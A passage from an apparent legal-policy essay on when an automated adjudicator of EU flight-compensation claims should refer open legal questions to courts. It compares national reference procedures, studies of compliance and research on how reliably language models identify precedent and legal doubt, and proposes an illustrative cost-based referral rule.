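Several European countries have procedures for legal questions that recur. These procedures mainly serve national law and cannot settle an open question about the flight regulation, but they are useful models for rationing a high court's time.

Since 2012, Dutch civil judges have been able to put a question to their Supreme Court if the answer matters to many other disputes with similar facts. In March 2021, a judge in Roermond asked whether businesses such as cafés still owed full rent while the government kept them closed during the pandemic. The Supreme Court answered that December that landlord and tenant should in principle share the burden equally, after deducting state support and in proportion to the turnover lost. Such an answer would be very useful to an automated adjudicator, which could apply the formula to thousands of leases.

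Italy added Article 363-bis to its code of civil procedure in a reform that took effect in 2023. It lets a lower court send the Court of Cassation a question that is unresolved, seriously difficult and likely to arise in many cases. The Rome court used the procedure in the dispute over safe countries, before the government changed the law. It asked whether a judge could disregard the ministerial decree that listed Tunisia as safe. Italian judges had disagreed about this, as Serio and Conti (2025) explain in *Brevi note sul rinvio pregiudiziale ex art.363 bis c.p.c.*

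The Court of Cassation answered that judges may disregard a listing that manifestly conflicts with the legal criteria. By then the list had moved from the decree into legislation, so the answer covered only cases under the older rules. Any system that holds claims for a year or more could face the same problem. It would then need to separate its claims by date and ask again about the newer ones.

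French judges can ask the Conseil d'État or the Court of Cassation for an opinion on a new and seriously difficult question that arises in numerous disputes. If no opinion arrives within three months, the judge can go ahead without one.

Germany's procedure addresses a different problem, which is that companies facing thousands of similar lawsuits often settled or withdrew an appeal just before the Federal Court of Justice could rule on it. Since 31 October 2024, that court has been able to name a pending appeal as a lead case and rule on its legal questions even if the parties end the appeal. It named the first lead case that day, in a claim over a leak of Facebook users' data, and gave judgment less than three weeks later. A similar power would stop an airline from avoiding a ruling by settling with the lead passenger. But the German court can use its power only once an appeal has reached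 it, and €250 claims rarely reach that court.

| Country | Who starts the procedure | Time limit | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | A lower court | None in the statute | The referring court must follow it |
| Italy | A lower court | 90 days to admit or reject the question | Binding in the referring court's case |
| France | A lower court | Three months for the opinion | Advisory |
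| Germany | The Federal Court of Justice | None in the statute | Guidance for other courts |

All four procedures require the question to matter in many cases. Neither Article 267 nor the uniform act on certification has this condition, so a court can refer a question that will never arise again. The condition makes good sense for an automated adjudicator, because it could count how many of its claims depend on each question, whereas a single judge has to guess.

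### The flight claims, grouped and ungrouped

If the invented system sent 4,000 separate requests in one year, it would add about seven years to the Court of Justice's queue at the court's present pace. Grouping the claims and sending one request for each of the 25 open questions would add about 16 days.

The 25 requests would affect the General Court more, because it would have to answer them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Implementation of Article 50b of the Statute of the Court of Justice* (2025) lists every request in the six areas between October 2024 and June 2025. Only 16 of the 66 were about passenger compensation, a rate of roughly 21 a year for the whole EU. The invented system would more than double that rate. Six of the 16 came from one local court, in Königs Wusterhausen near Berlin's airport, and five of those six bear the name of the claims company Flightright.

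That is still manageable for one system. If all 27 member states ran one and each sent 25 questions, the total would be 675, more than the EU courts now receive in all fields. Many would be duplicates, however, since every system would apply the same regulation. A public register of questions being prepared for referral would let one system pause its claims until the court had answered another system's question. The load should also fall after the first few years, because an answer normally settles the question for later claims.

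If a court still insisted on a quota of, say, five questions a year, the invented system would send the largest question, which affects 2,000 claims, and four of the smaller ones, which together affect about 333. The five answers would resolve 58 percent of the 4,000 claims. Human judges could decide the other 1,667 or so individually, which is a lot of work but far less than deciding 200,000.

### Differences that grouping hides

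Grouping is safe only if the claims in a group raise the same question, but software is likely to sort them by features that are easy to read from the file. It might group every claim in which a problem with one flight delayed the next, even though in some the aircraft arrived late and in others the airline chose to hold the later flight.

That choice decided the Düsseldorf case about a delayed flight to Varna. Agence Europe's *Air passenger compensation* reports that the General Court refused to excuse an airline when its autonomous decision had caused the later delay. A system that treated all knock-on delays as one question might have applied this ruling to flights where the airline had no choice.

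A case may also raise a legal problem outside the regulation that the software uses to sort claims. The Court of Justice kept two of the 16 passenger cases, although both were flight claims. One also concerned consumer protection in package tours, and the other an air transport agreement with Switzerland. A system that checks only the route, the delay and the airline's excuse might have classified both as routine.

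Even the Italian references, which everyone treated as one dispute, raised different questions. In June 2024, five months before Rome, the Florence court asked whether a state could make exceptions for categories of people and, if so, whether it could define those categories by criteria that were hard to assess. The Bologna court asked whether judges had to set aside a list contained in a statute. The Rome court asked, among other things, whether the government had to disclose its sources.

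The ruling in the Rome cases probably settled Florence's follow-up question, because the ruling did not allow the exceptions. But the Advocate General had proposed allowing them for clearly identified groups of people. If the Court had agreed, it would have needed to say how clearly those groups had to be identified, and Florence might have had to wait for a further ruling. Whether one ruling can settle a whole group of cases can thus depend on the answer, which nobody knows when the cases are grouped.

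Lawyers could test the groups before the system refers anything. If they read 60 claims chosen at random from a large group and found none that differed in a way that might matter, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the group differed. Testing all 25 groups would mean reading 1,500 claims, which would take one lawyer about ten weeks at the invented rate of 15 minutes a claim. But 5 percent of the largest group is 100 passengers. Each of them should be able to see the question the system has referred on her behalf and tell a human reviewer why her claim is different.

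When it is unclear whether two sets of claims raise the same question, the system should keep them separate. If they do, the court loses a little time and can answer the duplicate with a short order. If the system wrongly merges them, some passengers will get the answer to a different question, and no court will ever consider the one their claims raise.

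## What lower courts do with the answer

When the EU Court of Justice or a state supreme court answers a question, the referring court must apply the answer, and so must every other court that faces the same point. An automated adjudicator would therefore have to apply the answers to its own questions and also notice and apply the answers that other courts had requested.

### Whom an answer binds

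The Court of Justice ruled in 1969 that its answer binds the court that asked. According to Salomon's *What Happens After the Court of Justice Has Given its Ruling?* (2025), the answer also binds any court that hears a later appeal in the same dispute. These courts must follow the Court's reasons as well as the formal ruling at the end of the judgment.

Rulings affect other courts indirectly. In *International Chemical Corporation* (1981), the Court held that a national court may not apply an EU act that the Court has declared void in another case. Salomon argues that rulings on interpretation also extend to every national court, because they become part of the provision they explain, which all national courts must apply. A court that disagrees can refer the question again, as courts did after *Sturgeon*. Lenaerts argues that it should rely on this kind of dialogue and never depart from a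 ruling on its own.

American federal courts must treat a state court's answer as authoritative (Seron, 1983, *Certifying Questions of State Law*). They must still check that the state law satisfies the US Constitution, as in *Clay*.

### Whether referring courts comply

Most studies suggest that national courts apply the Court of Justice's answers. In *The Preliminary Reference Process*, Nyikos (2003) calls the expectation that they will overwhelmingly do so "implementation prejudice" and argues that it changes how litigants behave. A party who loses in Luxembourg often does what the ruling requires before the national court can decide, which leaves no national judgment for researchers to count. An airline might pay the lead passenger at this point, but the claims system would still have to change its rule for everyone else.

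Hungary is a fairly hard test of whether courts follow the answers they receive, because the general climate there was often hostile to EU obligations. *After the Judgment*, an article in the Common Market Law Review, examined how Hungarian courts applied the answers to their own references from 2004 to 2019 and found "only a handful of problematic cases".

*Report on Judicial Cooperation in Follow Up Judgments in Environmental Matters* (Squintani and Kalisvaart, 2021) gives the most detailed figures. It combines several studies of environmental cases from Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The studies covered 64 cases in which the EU Court of Justice had answered a reference, and the researchers classed 52 of them (81 percent) as cooperative.

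| What happened after the answer | Cases | Classed as |
|---|---|---|
| The court applied the ruling in full | 41 | Cooperative |
| The losing party withdrew first | 5 | Cooperative |
| The court applied only the part it found relevant | 3 | Cooperative |
| The court first asked its constitutional court for clarification | 2 | Cooperative |
| The court withdrew its question and applied an earlier ruling | 1 | Cooperative |
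| The court questioned the ruling or dealt with part of the issue alone | 4 | Uncooperative |
| The court applied the ruling as if it were national case law | 3 | Uncooperative |
| A change in the law or facts made the ruling irrelevant | 3 | Uncooperative |
| The court ignored the ruling | 2 | Uncooperative |

The share of cases counted as uncooperative looks too high. In one Swedish case, a lower court applied the right criteria but cited Sweden's Supreme Court instead of the Court of Justice. In another, the prosecution dropped the charges because Sweden had abolished the offence during the proceedings. Six cases fall into those two categories, which leaves only six of the 64 in which a court ignored the ruling, questioned it or decided part of the issue differently. All nine Swedish cases count as uncooperative, and a different researcher classified them, so some of the contrast between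 countries may come from how each researcher classified cases.

ACA-Europe's *Follow-Up Decisions* (2026) is a bulletin on what national courts did with the answers they received from the Court of Justice. All 22 decisions in two recent issues apply the Court's ruling. The Liège Labour Court in Belgium had ordered a municipality to stop banning its employees from wearing religious symbols, but after the answer arrived, it overturned its own order and, in January 2026, upheld the ban. However, the bulletin covers only decisions that reached the Court's research staff, and a court that ignores a ruling has little reason to send in its judgment.

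Open refusals to follow an answer are rare. The best-known came in May 2020, when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to follow an answer it had requested about the European Central Bank's bond purchases.

### Courts and governments that never asked

Compliance is less certain in courts other than the one that referred the question. Squintani and Kalisvaart describe a Slovak dispute over whether an environmental group could take part in proceedings about protected animals. The Court of Justice rewrote the Slovak judge's question and, in the judge's view, answered only part of it. The judge followed the ruling anyway and gave environmental groups much better access to the courts. Other Slovak courts then declined to do the same, which a study of the referring court alone would have missed.

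Judges encounter most rulings in everyday cases in which nobody makes a reference. Pivoda's Oxford thesis, *The ECJ's Precedents as Means of EU Integration* (2022), uses automated text analysis and close reading to study how the Czech Supreme Administrative Court uses EU rulings in such cases. He argues that asking whether judges follow or reject a ruling misses most of what they do. They may rely on it heavily or cite it only symbolically, and they choose which part to quote. He also cites surveys in which judges from four countries doubted their own knowledge of EU law, and research that attributes the problem partly to the length of the Court's judgments and judges' limited language skills.

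Software could read every ruling in any language on the day the Court publishes it, which would largely remove those obstacles. Symbolic citation would remain a problem, because a language model can easily cite the right judgment for a result it would have reached anyway.

Governments have ignored rulings more openly. Salomon's main example is his own case, so he is not a neutral source, though he also interviewed five activists, lawyers and European Commission officials. In August 2019 he refused to show his travel documents at the Austrian border because he thought the check broke EU law, and the authorities fined him €36. In *Landespolizeidirektion Steiermark* (2022), the Court of Justice held that a country in the Schengen area, which normally has no checks at its internal borders, may bring them back for at most six months unless a new threat arises. The Austrian court that had asked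 the question applied the answer within about six weeks and found that Austria had shown no new threat since November 2017.

The Austrian government did not enforce the fine and repaid most of Salomon's legal costs. But in May 2022 it extended the checks for another six months. It claimed a new threat, though it gave much the same reasons about migration as before. Salomon calls this "contained compliance", the political scientist Lisa Conant's term for when a government obeys a ruling in the litigant's case but ignores its wider consequences. Germany, France, Denmark and Sweden kept their checks too. Denmark's justice minister told parliament that the threat was new enough, but conceded that the Court of Justice might disagree.

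Nobody brought follow-up lawsuits in Austria, Denmark or Sweden. Activists brought them in Germany, but the administrative courts had dismissed their cases when Salomon wrote. In 2024 the EU amended the border rules to allow much longer checks. The problem extends beyond border checks. The *Non-Implementation Reports* from re:constitution examined 382 Court of Justice rulings and found a pattern of delay, partial compliance and some outright defiance by member states.

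### The American evidence

Much less is known about what happens after a state court answers a certified question. Seron sent her questionnaire to 64 federal judges who had sat in 49 recent cases in which state courts had answered certified questions. Of the 49 judges who replied, 21 (43 percent) said that the answer had resolved the case. In the other cases, the federal court presumably still had facts or federal issues to decide. Because the figure counts judges' replies, it could include the same case more than once.

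One judge had already ruled on an unclear state statute when he discovered that he could certify the question to the state court. He withdrew his order and did so, and the state court took the opposite view. He pointed out that otherwise people in that state could have relied only on his opinion, though he had never practised there. But certification does not always help. In an early case against a tobacco company, the Fifth Circuit learned seven years after the case had ended that it had certified the wrong question.

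The 1995 survey in *Certification Comes of Age* covered how certification was used and opinions of it. No American study seems to have compared a large set of answers with the federal judgments that followed, or checked whether later courts applied the answers. Such a study might find mismatches, since federal judges disagreed sharply in *Mckesson* about what the Louisiana Supreme Court had decided.

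### How much an answer settles

Some answers leave the referring court with almost nothing to do. In one case, Greece had ordered a company to repay farm aid. Under Greek law, the five-year time limit for reclaiming the money started when the authorities established the irregularity. The Court of Justice held that the limit runs from the date of the irregularity and that countries may not choose another starting point, an answer that software could apply with a single date field. Greece's Council of State then ruled for the company, ACA-Europe reports.

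Other answers give guidance. A Bulgarian court had to decide whether to hand over a Bulgarian whom France wanted to prosecute for offences in several countries, including Bulgaria. The Court of Justice said that the connection to Bulgaria was not enough to justify a refusal, and explained how to work out which country was better placed to investigate. The Bulgarian judges considered the circumstances and ordered his surrender in March 2026.

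An answer can also leave the main decision to the referring court. In one case, the Swedish police changed how they paid suppliers under an existing contract without inviting new bids. The legal test was whether the change fundamentally altered the balance of the contract. Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court had to judge that for itself, and decided in January 2026 that the change did not.

Judges described cases to Squintani and Kalisvaart in which the Court of Justice had set criteria (ten cases) or given a yes or no (six). In 13 of 14 cases, the judges said the answer had enabled them to decide, but they were reporting on cases they knew, and usually only one judge responded per country. They found yes-or-no answers easy to apply and had more trouble with open criteria and rewritten questions. The German judge complained that some criteria are so vague that lawyers argue about what they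 mean, and the ruling creates new disputes.

The Court's rulings on air passenger rights show the same range. *Sturgeon* set a fixed threshold of three hours, while *Wallentin-Hermann* gave national courts a test to guide them on technical faults. An airline that proves extraordinary circumstances must also show that it took all reasonable measures to avoid the delay, and the Court has largely left national judges to decide what was reasonable.

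### From a judgment to a changed system

Suppose the invented flight-claims system had referred the question about the pilots' strike in *Airhelp* and received the same answer. A human judge would read the judgment and apply it to the next case, but the machine's operator would have to change the software to apply it.

A lawyer would first have to state the rule, which the Court worded to cover more than pilots' strikes. A strike by any group of the airline's own staff whom it needs to operate a flight does not excuse the airline, provided that a union called the strike to support the workers' demands and followed national rules, such as those on notice.

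The lawyer then has to work out what the rule covers. It includes cabin crew but not air traffic controllers, who do not work for the airline. It does not deal with strikes that break the national rules. For those she would need to look further, and would find the Court's ruling on one wildcat strike in *Krüsemann* (2018). She should also record which version of the regulation the ruling interprets, because legislators can later change the law, as they did with the border checks.

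The parties can change the facts too. In a Finnish case that Squintani and Kalisvaart describe, the Court of Justice ruled that strict rules on burning waste did not apply to a power plant that burned purified gas made from waste. The operator then decided to stop purifying the gas, and the Finnish court had to refer the case again. Airlines could respond to a ruling about their own staff by moving work to contractors, and somebody would have to notice that the old answer no longer fitted the facts.

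Updating a program made of written rules means editing a rule. A trained model is harder to update, because thousands of old refusals in its training files may outweigh one new judgment. Putting the new rule in a separate layer that overrides the model on this point would be safer. The operator should store the judgment beside the rule, so that later changes start from the Court's words rather than a summary.

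The claim form may also need to change. If it records only "strike", the system cannot determine whose staff walked out. Polish officials used a similar difficulty as an excuse when they refused to register a same-sex couple's German marriage, saying the headings in the civil register were for a man and a woman. In March 2026, after an answer from the EU Court of Justice, Poland's Supreme Administrative Court held that officials had to register the marriage despite such technical problems.

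Next, lawyers should decide a set of past claims by hand and compare their results with the system's. They should choose awkward claims, such as those involving cabin crew, air traffic controllers or a contractor's baggage handlers. They should also run the same claims through the system with the new rule switched off. If the results don't change, either the system was already right or it is citing the ruling without using it, the equivalent of Pivoda's symbolic citation.

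Once the test results are satisfactory, the system can rerun the held claims and any provisional decisions that the law allows it to reopen. The operator should record who stated the rule, who tested it, who approved it and when.

The person who approves the change should not work for the operator. Otherwise the operator could practise contained compliance by paying the lead passenger and leaving the rule unchanged for everybody else. It could also find something new about each later strike, much as the Austrian government kept finding new threats. If other countries ran similar systems, each system would have to go through the same steps, even when another had referred the question. Each operator would need to assign someone to read every ruling on the regulation, whoever had referred the question.

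### Answers that hand the problem back

These steps work poorly when the answer is a balancing test. Suppose the system refers the question of whether a strike at an airport excuses an airline, and the Court in Luxembourg replies that it can, if the airline took all reasonable measures. After more than a year, the system has a test but must still work out the result. If it estimates what is reasonable from old files, it is still guessing, though it can now cite the Court's judgment in support.

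A human court can sometimes make the test more precise. After a ruling on logging in the nesting season, Estonia's Supreme Court held in January 2026 that forest managers must take the harm to birds into account if they can reasonably expect ten pairs to nest per hectare. Software can apply a number like that. But the judges who adopted it had the authority to do so and had heard a real dispute. If the software's operator decided that an airline has done enough once it has spent two hours looking for another aircraft, the operator would be making law without that authority.

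Without such a ruling, people have to weigh whether the airline did enough. They may need to make far fewer decisions than there are claims, because what the airline did is often the same for everyone on the flight. If the 2,000 claims came from 50 strikes, another invented figure, lawyers or judges could make one decision per strike, and the system could apply each decision to about 40 passengers. A strike would need several decisions if the airline had treated some flights differently.

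### One misreading in every claim

A machine should be better than a court system at following a clear answer, because a single machine cannot split as the Slovak courts did, with one judge following the ruling and others refusing. But it would apply a misreading, like a wrong guess, to every claim. If the operator turned *Airhelp* into a rule that strikes never excuse an airline, the machine would also wrongly order compensation for every passenger whose flight was delayed by an air traffic controllers' strike.

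The operator could limit the damage by releasing the new rule in stages. With 2,800 claims on hold, as in the earlier example, the system might first decide 100 chosen at random and then stop for a month. If a misreading affected 5 percent of the claims, that batch would have a better than 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. An airline would probably notice a payment it did not owe. A passenger is less likely to question a refusal that cites the Court of Justice, so a human lawyer should read every refusal in the first batch before the system decides the rest.

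## A referral rule for an automated adjudicator

An automated adjudicator first has to detect when it needs a court to answer a legal question. Based on the CILFIT exceptions, it could run three tests on every claim: whether the question is relevant, whether the Court of Justice has already answered it, and whether any reasonable doubt remains. None is fully reliable, and the test for doubt is the weakest.

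### Testing relevance

Software can test whether a question is relevant by deciding the same claim once under each possible reading of the rule. If every run gives the same result, it can drop the question. A judge would find this tedious, but rerunning a claim takes very little computation.

If a claim raises two open questions, the system has to test every combination of answers. Suppose the airline blames a strike and also says the passenger checked in too late, and it is unclear whether either excuses the airline. If the system assumes that the late check-in defeats the claim, the strike question will look irrelevant in every run. With two possible answers to each question, four runs cover all the combinations.

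The test fails if the list omits the reading that would change the result. In *Sturgeon*, the German court's question did not include the reading on which the passengers won compensation. A list can also omit a reading that depends on a fact the claim form doesn't record.

Language models may make such omissions more likely. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge who used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. Asking a model what a word means assumes there is one correct answer, and the reply can leave out the rival readings the parties are arguing about. The system should therefore ask for the best argument for the passenger and the best argument for the airline, then work out which reading each argument depends on.

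### Looking for an earlier answer

The system must also search for a ruling that already settles the point, and report when there isn't one. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. American judges often cite a case and summarise in brackets what it decided. An existing test set hides that summary and offers five candidate summaries. Demir replaced the correct one in 1,670 of the 5,314 items with a similar summary from another case, and added the option "none" to every item.

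When no candidate was correct, the six text-generating models still picked one between 38 percent of the time (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86 percent of the time (the much older GPT-4o-mini). Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 81 percent of the time. A flight-claims system that made this mistake would treat an open question as settled and cite a real judgment that doesn't settle it.

Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong candidate in 30 percent of the items that had no correct one. But it also answered "none" in 26 percent of the items that did have one, and in a referral system those answers would send needless questions to the court. Most of the text-generating models were small and cheap, and all those with a reasoning setting ran at or near its lowest level, so the best current models might do better.

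When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model gave the same one, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of items, but unnecessary human reviews rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent.

A relevant ruling may still not be binding on the point. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) lists what a machine has to get right, including which courts' rulings bind, which version of the law applied at the time, and which parts of a judgment decided the case and which were remarks in passing. For flight claims, the first two are fairly easy, because only the EU courts can settle the regulation's meaning for everyone and software can compare dates. It is harder to tell whether the earlier case raised the same point. A lawyer should therefore check the paragraph the system relies on, and one check would cover every claim decided on that paragraph.

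### Testing for doubt

Software could test for doubt by asking a model the same question several times in different words and treating a change of answer as a sign that the law is unclear.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) show in *Prompting from the bench* why this would not work with older models. They asked 15 models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 3, about 138 insurance scenarios, such as whether a satnav counts as a car "accessory". They worded each question in nine ways, for example by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes" or by adding a negative. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same answer all nine times.

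GPT-4 accounted for five of those nine. A system built on GPT-4 that referred a question whenever the wording changed the answer would have referred 133 of the 138 scenarios. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether they disagree that somebody is not covered. But an operator who wants to avoid references could easily try different wordings until the model gives the answer the operator wants. The wordings should therefore be public and fixed in advance.

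Purushothama and colleagues report on a follow-up by Petersen and others in which GPT-5, a newer model, was relatively robust to changes of wording when it used its reasoning mode, though its answers still didn't match those of ordinary readers well. They also describe an experiment in which the law professor Jonathan Choi gave various models 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found considerable sensitivity to wording. Some of the paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so a change of answer wasn't always a mistake.

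Models can even change their answers when the wording stays the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) compiled 500 hard questions from real cases and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win. Even with randomness set to zero, the models sometimes picked a different side when asked the same question again.

Yet models can be very consistent when they have a clear rule to apply. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a later experiment on which state's or country's law governs a dispute. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes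 made mistakes, while AI models made none.

If a model keeps changing its answer to a question, the question may be open, provided that the model answers settled questions consistently. The operator can check this by mixing in questions that the Court of Justice has already answered. If the model's answers to those also vary, the variation is not a sign of legal doubt.

Another way to look for doubt is to test whether arguments change the model's answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which some models wrote arguments for each side of a hard legal question and others acted as judges. The researchers measured how much the judges' answers varied with the arguments. An adjudicator could run the same test before deciding a claim, again with settled questions as a comparison, because some models may change their answers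 in response to any well-written argument.

### Several models with the same mistake

The adjudicator could also ask several models and refer the question if they disagree. Disagreement is useful evidence that the question is open, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it is settled than one would expect from the number of models.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of the same model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The calculation starts from the correlation between the copies' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide:

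independent forecasters = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

With ten copies and the average correlation of 0.68, this gives 10 / 7.1, or 1.4.

Buying the models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By the same formula, the three count as only about 1.2 independent forecasters, possibly because they all learned from much the same public internet. If most websites repeat an airline's view of the strike exception, all three models may have learned it.

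Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns against reading too much into such figures. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will often agree, even if they share nothing and neither influenced the other. Anyone trying to fix the problem needs to know this, because more varied training data would not make a hard question easier. The cause matters less to an adjudicator deciding whether to refer, because if the models tend to be wrong together, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

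Those studies concern forecasting, but *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found something similar in law. Three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers from Thai bar exams. The examiners and models agreed where the marking rules prescribed what to do. Where the rules gave no guidance, the examiners split between two coherent readings, while 22 of the 26 models gave marks at or near the majority's reading. The study is small, but this failure would hurt a referral system, because a panel of models would have reported near agreement on a point that divided the human experts.

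Human disagreement is therefore a better sign that a question is open. The persuadability study took its hard questions from appeals with a dissenting judge, because competent experts had reached different conclusions on them. Software could search for dissents and conflicting judgments across Europe much faster than a judge can, and under *Consorzio* such conflicts already call for particular vigilance. But many European courts publish no dissents, and a new question may have produced no judgments at all. Dissents and conflicting judgments would also become rarer as software took over small claims, because human judges would decide fewer of them. Human disagreement would then come mainly from the blind audits, in which two lawyers decide the same claim separately.

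The safest design would send a question to a lawyer whenever courts, auditors or models disagree among themselves, and the lawyer would decide whether the question is open. The design would never treat agreement between models as enough to declare a question closed.

### Putting a number on doubt

Some open questions will hardly be worth referring to a court, so the system also needs a reliable estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct.

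Training can bring a model's confidence into line with its results where the answers are known. For Qwen3-8B, a small model that runs on one computer, Demir measured an average gap between the two of 50 percentage points before training and about 2.5 afterwards. Simply asking a model how sure it is seems less reliable, as *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues in its title. However, when its tests, which were not about law, let the models decline to answer, all of them declined more often on questions they had previously got wrong.

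An open legal question has no correct answer to check a machine's answer against until a court gives one. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) warns that treating legal outcomes as fixed truths can misrepresent how law works. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), by contrast, tested contract interpretation where the right answer was known, namely the term the parties would have written, and found that interpreters could recover it from the context. A regulation may have no such answer to recover if the legislators never thought of the problem or deliberately left the text vague.

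A referral rule need only define the "right" answer as the one the answering court would give. The operator could then test the model on references that the Court of Justice decided after the model's training ended. The Court closes more than 500 a year, so this would be a reasonable sample, though few would concern passengers. The system's own record would grow slowly. If 20 of its first 25 sealed answers matched the court's, its true rate of agreement could still be anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent.

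In Petrić's study, the fully argued answers that national courts proposed matched the Court's only 55 percent of the time. A machine that reports 97 percent confidence on an open question should be required to have an exceptional record first.

### Chow's reject rule

In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should reject one and leave it to a person. His reject rule compares the cost of rejecting a character with the cost of misreading it. If checking a character by hand costs 2 cents and misreading it costs 10, the machine should reject it whenever the chance of a misreading is above 2/10, or 20 percent.

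Demir's scoring similarly counts one wrong citation as equal to a chosen number of unnecessary reviews. If the two count equally, a decision model working alone does about as well as any alternative. If a wrong citation counts five times as much, combining two models is always better. At ten times the weight, the best policy for most pairs sends more than half of all items to a person. Demir knows of no measurement of the real ratio, and thinks the lawyers who use the tool should choose which ratio to apply, rather than its supplier.

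A reference differs from a character in two ways. One answer can correct thousands of claims, and the court may decline to give it. The following rule adapts Chow's idea to allow for both. It is only an illustration, and no court or published proposal uses it:

refer if a(1 − p)nL > c + dw

The left side is the loss that a reference is expected to prevent. *a* is the chance that the court answers, *p* the chance that the machine's own answer is right, *n* the number of claims affected, and *L* the loss from each wrongly decided claim. The right side is the cost of the reference, where *c* is the cost of preparing and arguing it, *d* the cost of holding one claim for a month, and *w* the sum of the months each claim waits.

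### The rule applied to the flight claims

The figures in this example are invented, except the €250 and the Court of Justice's average wait of 16.9 months. The reference costs €30,000, holding a claim costs €2 a month, and a wrong guess would last three years before somebody corrected it. The example also assumes that the court is certain to answer.

The largest open question affects 2,000 claims a year, so a wrong answer would leave 6,000 claims, worth €1.5 million, wrongly decided. The ruling takes 16.9 months to arrive, by which time about 2,817 claims are waiting. Their waits range from zero to 16.9 months and average 8.45, for a total of about 23,800 claim-months. Holding them costs €47,600, which brings the cost of referral to €77,600. That is 5.2 percent of €1.5 million, so referral is worthwhile once the chance of a wrong answer exceeds about 5 percent.

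| | Largest question | One of the smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a year | 2,000 | 83 |
| Claims affected over three years (*n*) | 6,000 | 249 |
| Loss if the machine is wrong (*nL*) | €1,500,000 | €62,250 |
| Claim-months held (*w*) | 23,800 | 990 |
| Total cost of referral (*c + dw*) | €77,600 | €31,980 |
| Referral pays if doubt exceeds | 5% | 51% |

The smaller question needs ten times as much doubt to be referred because a reference costs about the same however many claims are involved. If the smaller question had only two possible readings, the rule would never refer it, because the machine would choose the likelier one and its chance of being wrong could not exceed 50 percent.

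If the court might refuse to answer, both thresholds rise. State courts accepted the Sixth Circuit's questions at a rate of 0.6. With *a* set to that rate, referring the largest question is worthwhile when doubt exceeds about 9 percent, and referring the smaller one is worthwhile when doubt exceeds about 86 percent.

How long a mistake lasts matters even more. If a wrong guess about the smaller question lasted nine years instead of three, referral would be worthwhile above 17 percent doubt instead of 51 percent. The federal predictions in Mississippi went unconfirmed for nine years, and three years may well be too optimistic for small claims that nobody appeals.

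The rule produces bad decisions if the operator enters the cost of waiting without considering who bears it. If each month of waiting cost a claimant €60 instead of €2 because she needed the money for rent, referring the largest question would be worthwhile only above 97 percent doubt, so the system would guess. The sensible response is to refer the question and pay her provisionally.

It also doesn't count the slightly longer wait that each reference causes for other people in the court's queue, or the help that each answer gives to courts and passengers outside the system. *L* measures unfairness rather than waste, because the €250 a passenger loses stays with the airline.

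The riskiest input is *p*, because the operator supplies it. Near the threshold, a model that is 96 percent sure would decide the largest question itself, while one that is 94 percent sure would refer it, and nobody can measure confidence that finely. Overestimating *p* can also cost more than underestimating it. If the true figure is 80 percent, letting the system decide the largest question has an expected cost of €300,000, nearly four times the cost of referring it. A regulator could therefore cap *p* at, say, 80 percent for any question that a lawyer has found to be open, until the system's record justified a higher cap. The system would then refer every open question affecting more than about 240 claims a year.

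### Why CILFIT takes no account of volume

The CILFIT exceptions do not depend on the number of claims or the amount of money at stake. A court of last instance must refer a relevant and doubtful question even if it affects only one person, as in *Costa v ENEL*, which concerned a Milan lawyer's small electricity bill. Under the illustrative rule, the judge in that case would have had to guess the answer instead of referring the question.

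For common questions, the rule may require referral where CILFIT does not. A judge who is 94 percent sure might fairly say that she has no reasonable doubt, especially since *Consorzio* held that another possible reading does not by itself create such doubt. The rule would still require referral if 2,000 claims a year depended on the question. A court that is free to refer could apply the rule this way without conflicting with EU law.

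An automated adjudicator that counted as a court of last instance could not use the rule to excuse a failure to refer. An open question affecting 83 claims would fall under the same duty as one affecting 2,000. In *Remling*, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument from caseload and repeated that such a court must itself take responsibility, "independently and with all the requisite attention", for deciding whether it has to refer. An operator's cost formula would be hard to reconcile with that responsibility.

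American certification is a better fit because federal judges have discretion and already consider delay and expense. But they also certify narrow and unusual questions that a rule based on the number of claims would exclude.

### Passengers with rare questions

Under the illustrative rule, the system would guess the answer for about 2,000 passengers a year with one of the 24 smaller questions, while another 2,000 with the largest question would get a court ruling. Passengers in the two groups have the same amount at stake and differ only in how many others share their problem. Some rare questions may also concern people with unusual needs, such as a passenger whose wheelchair the airline could not load.

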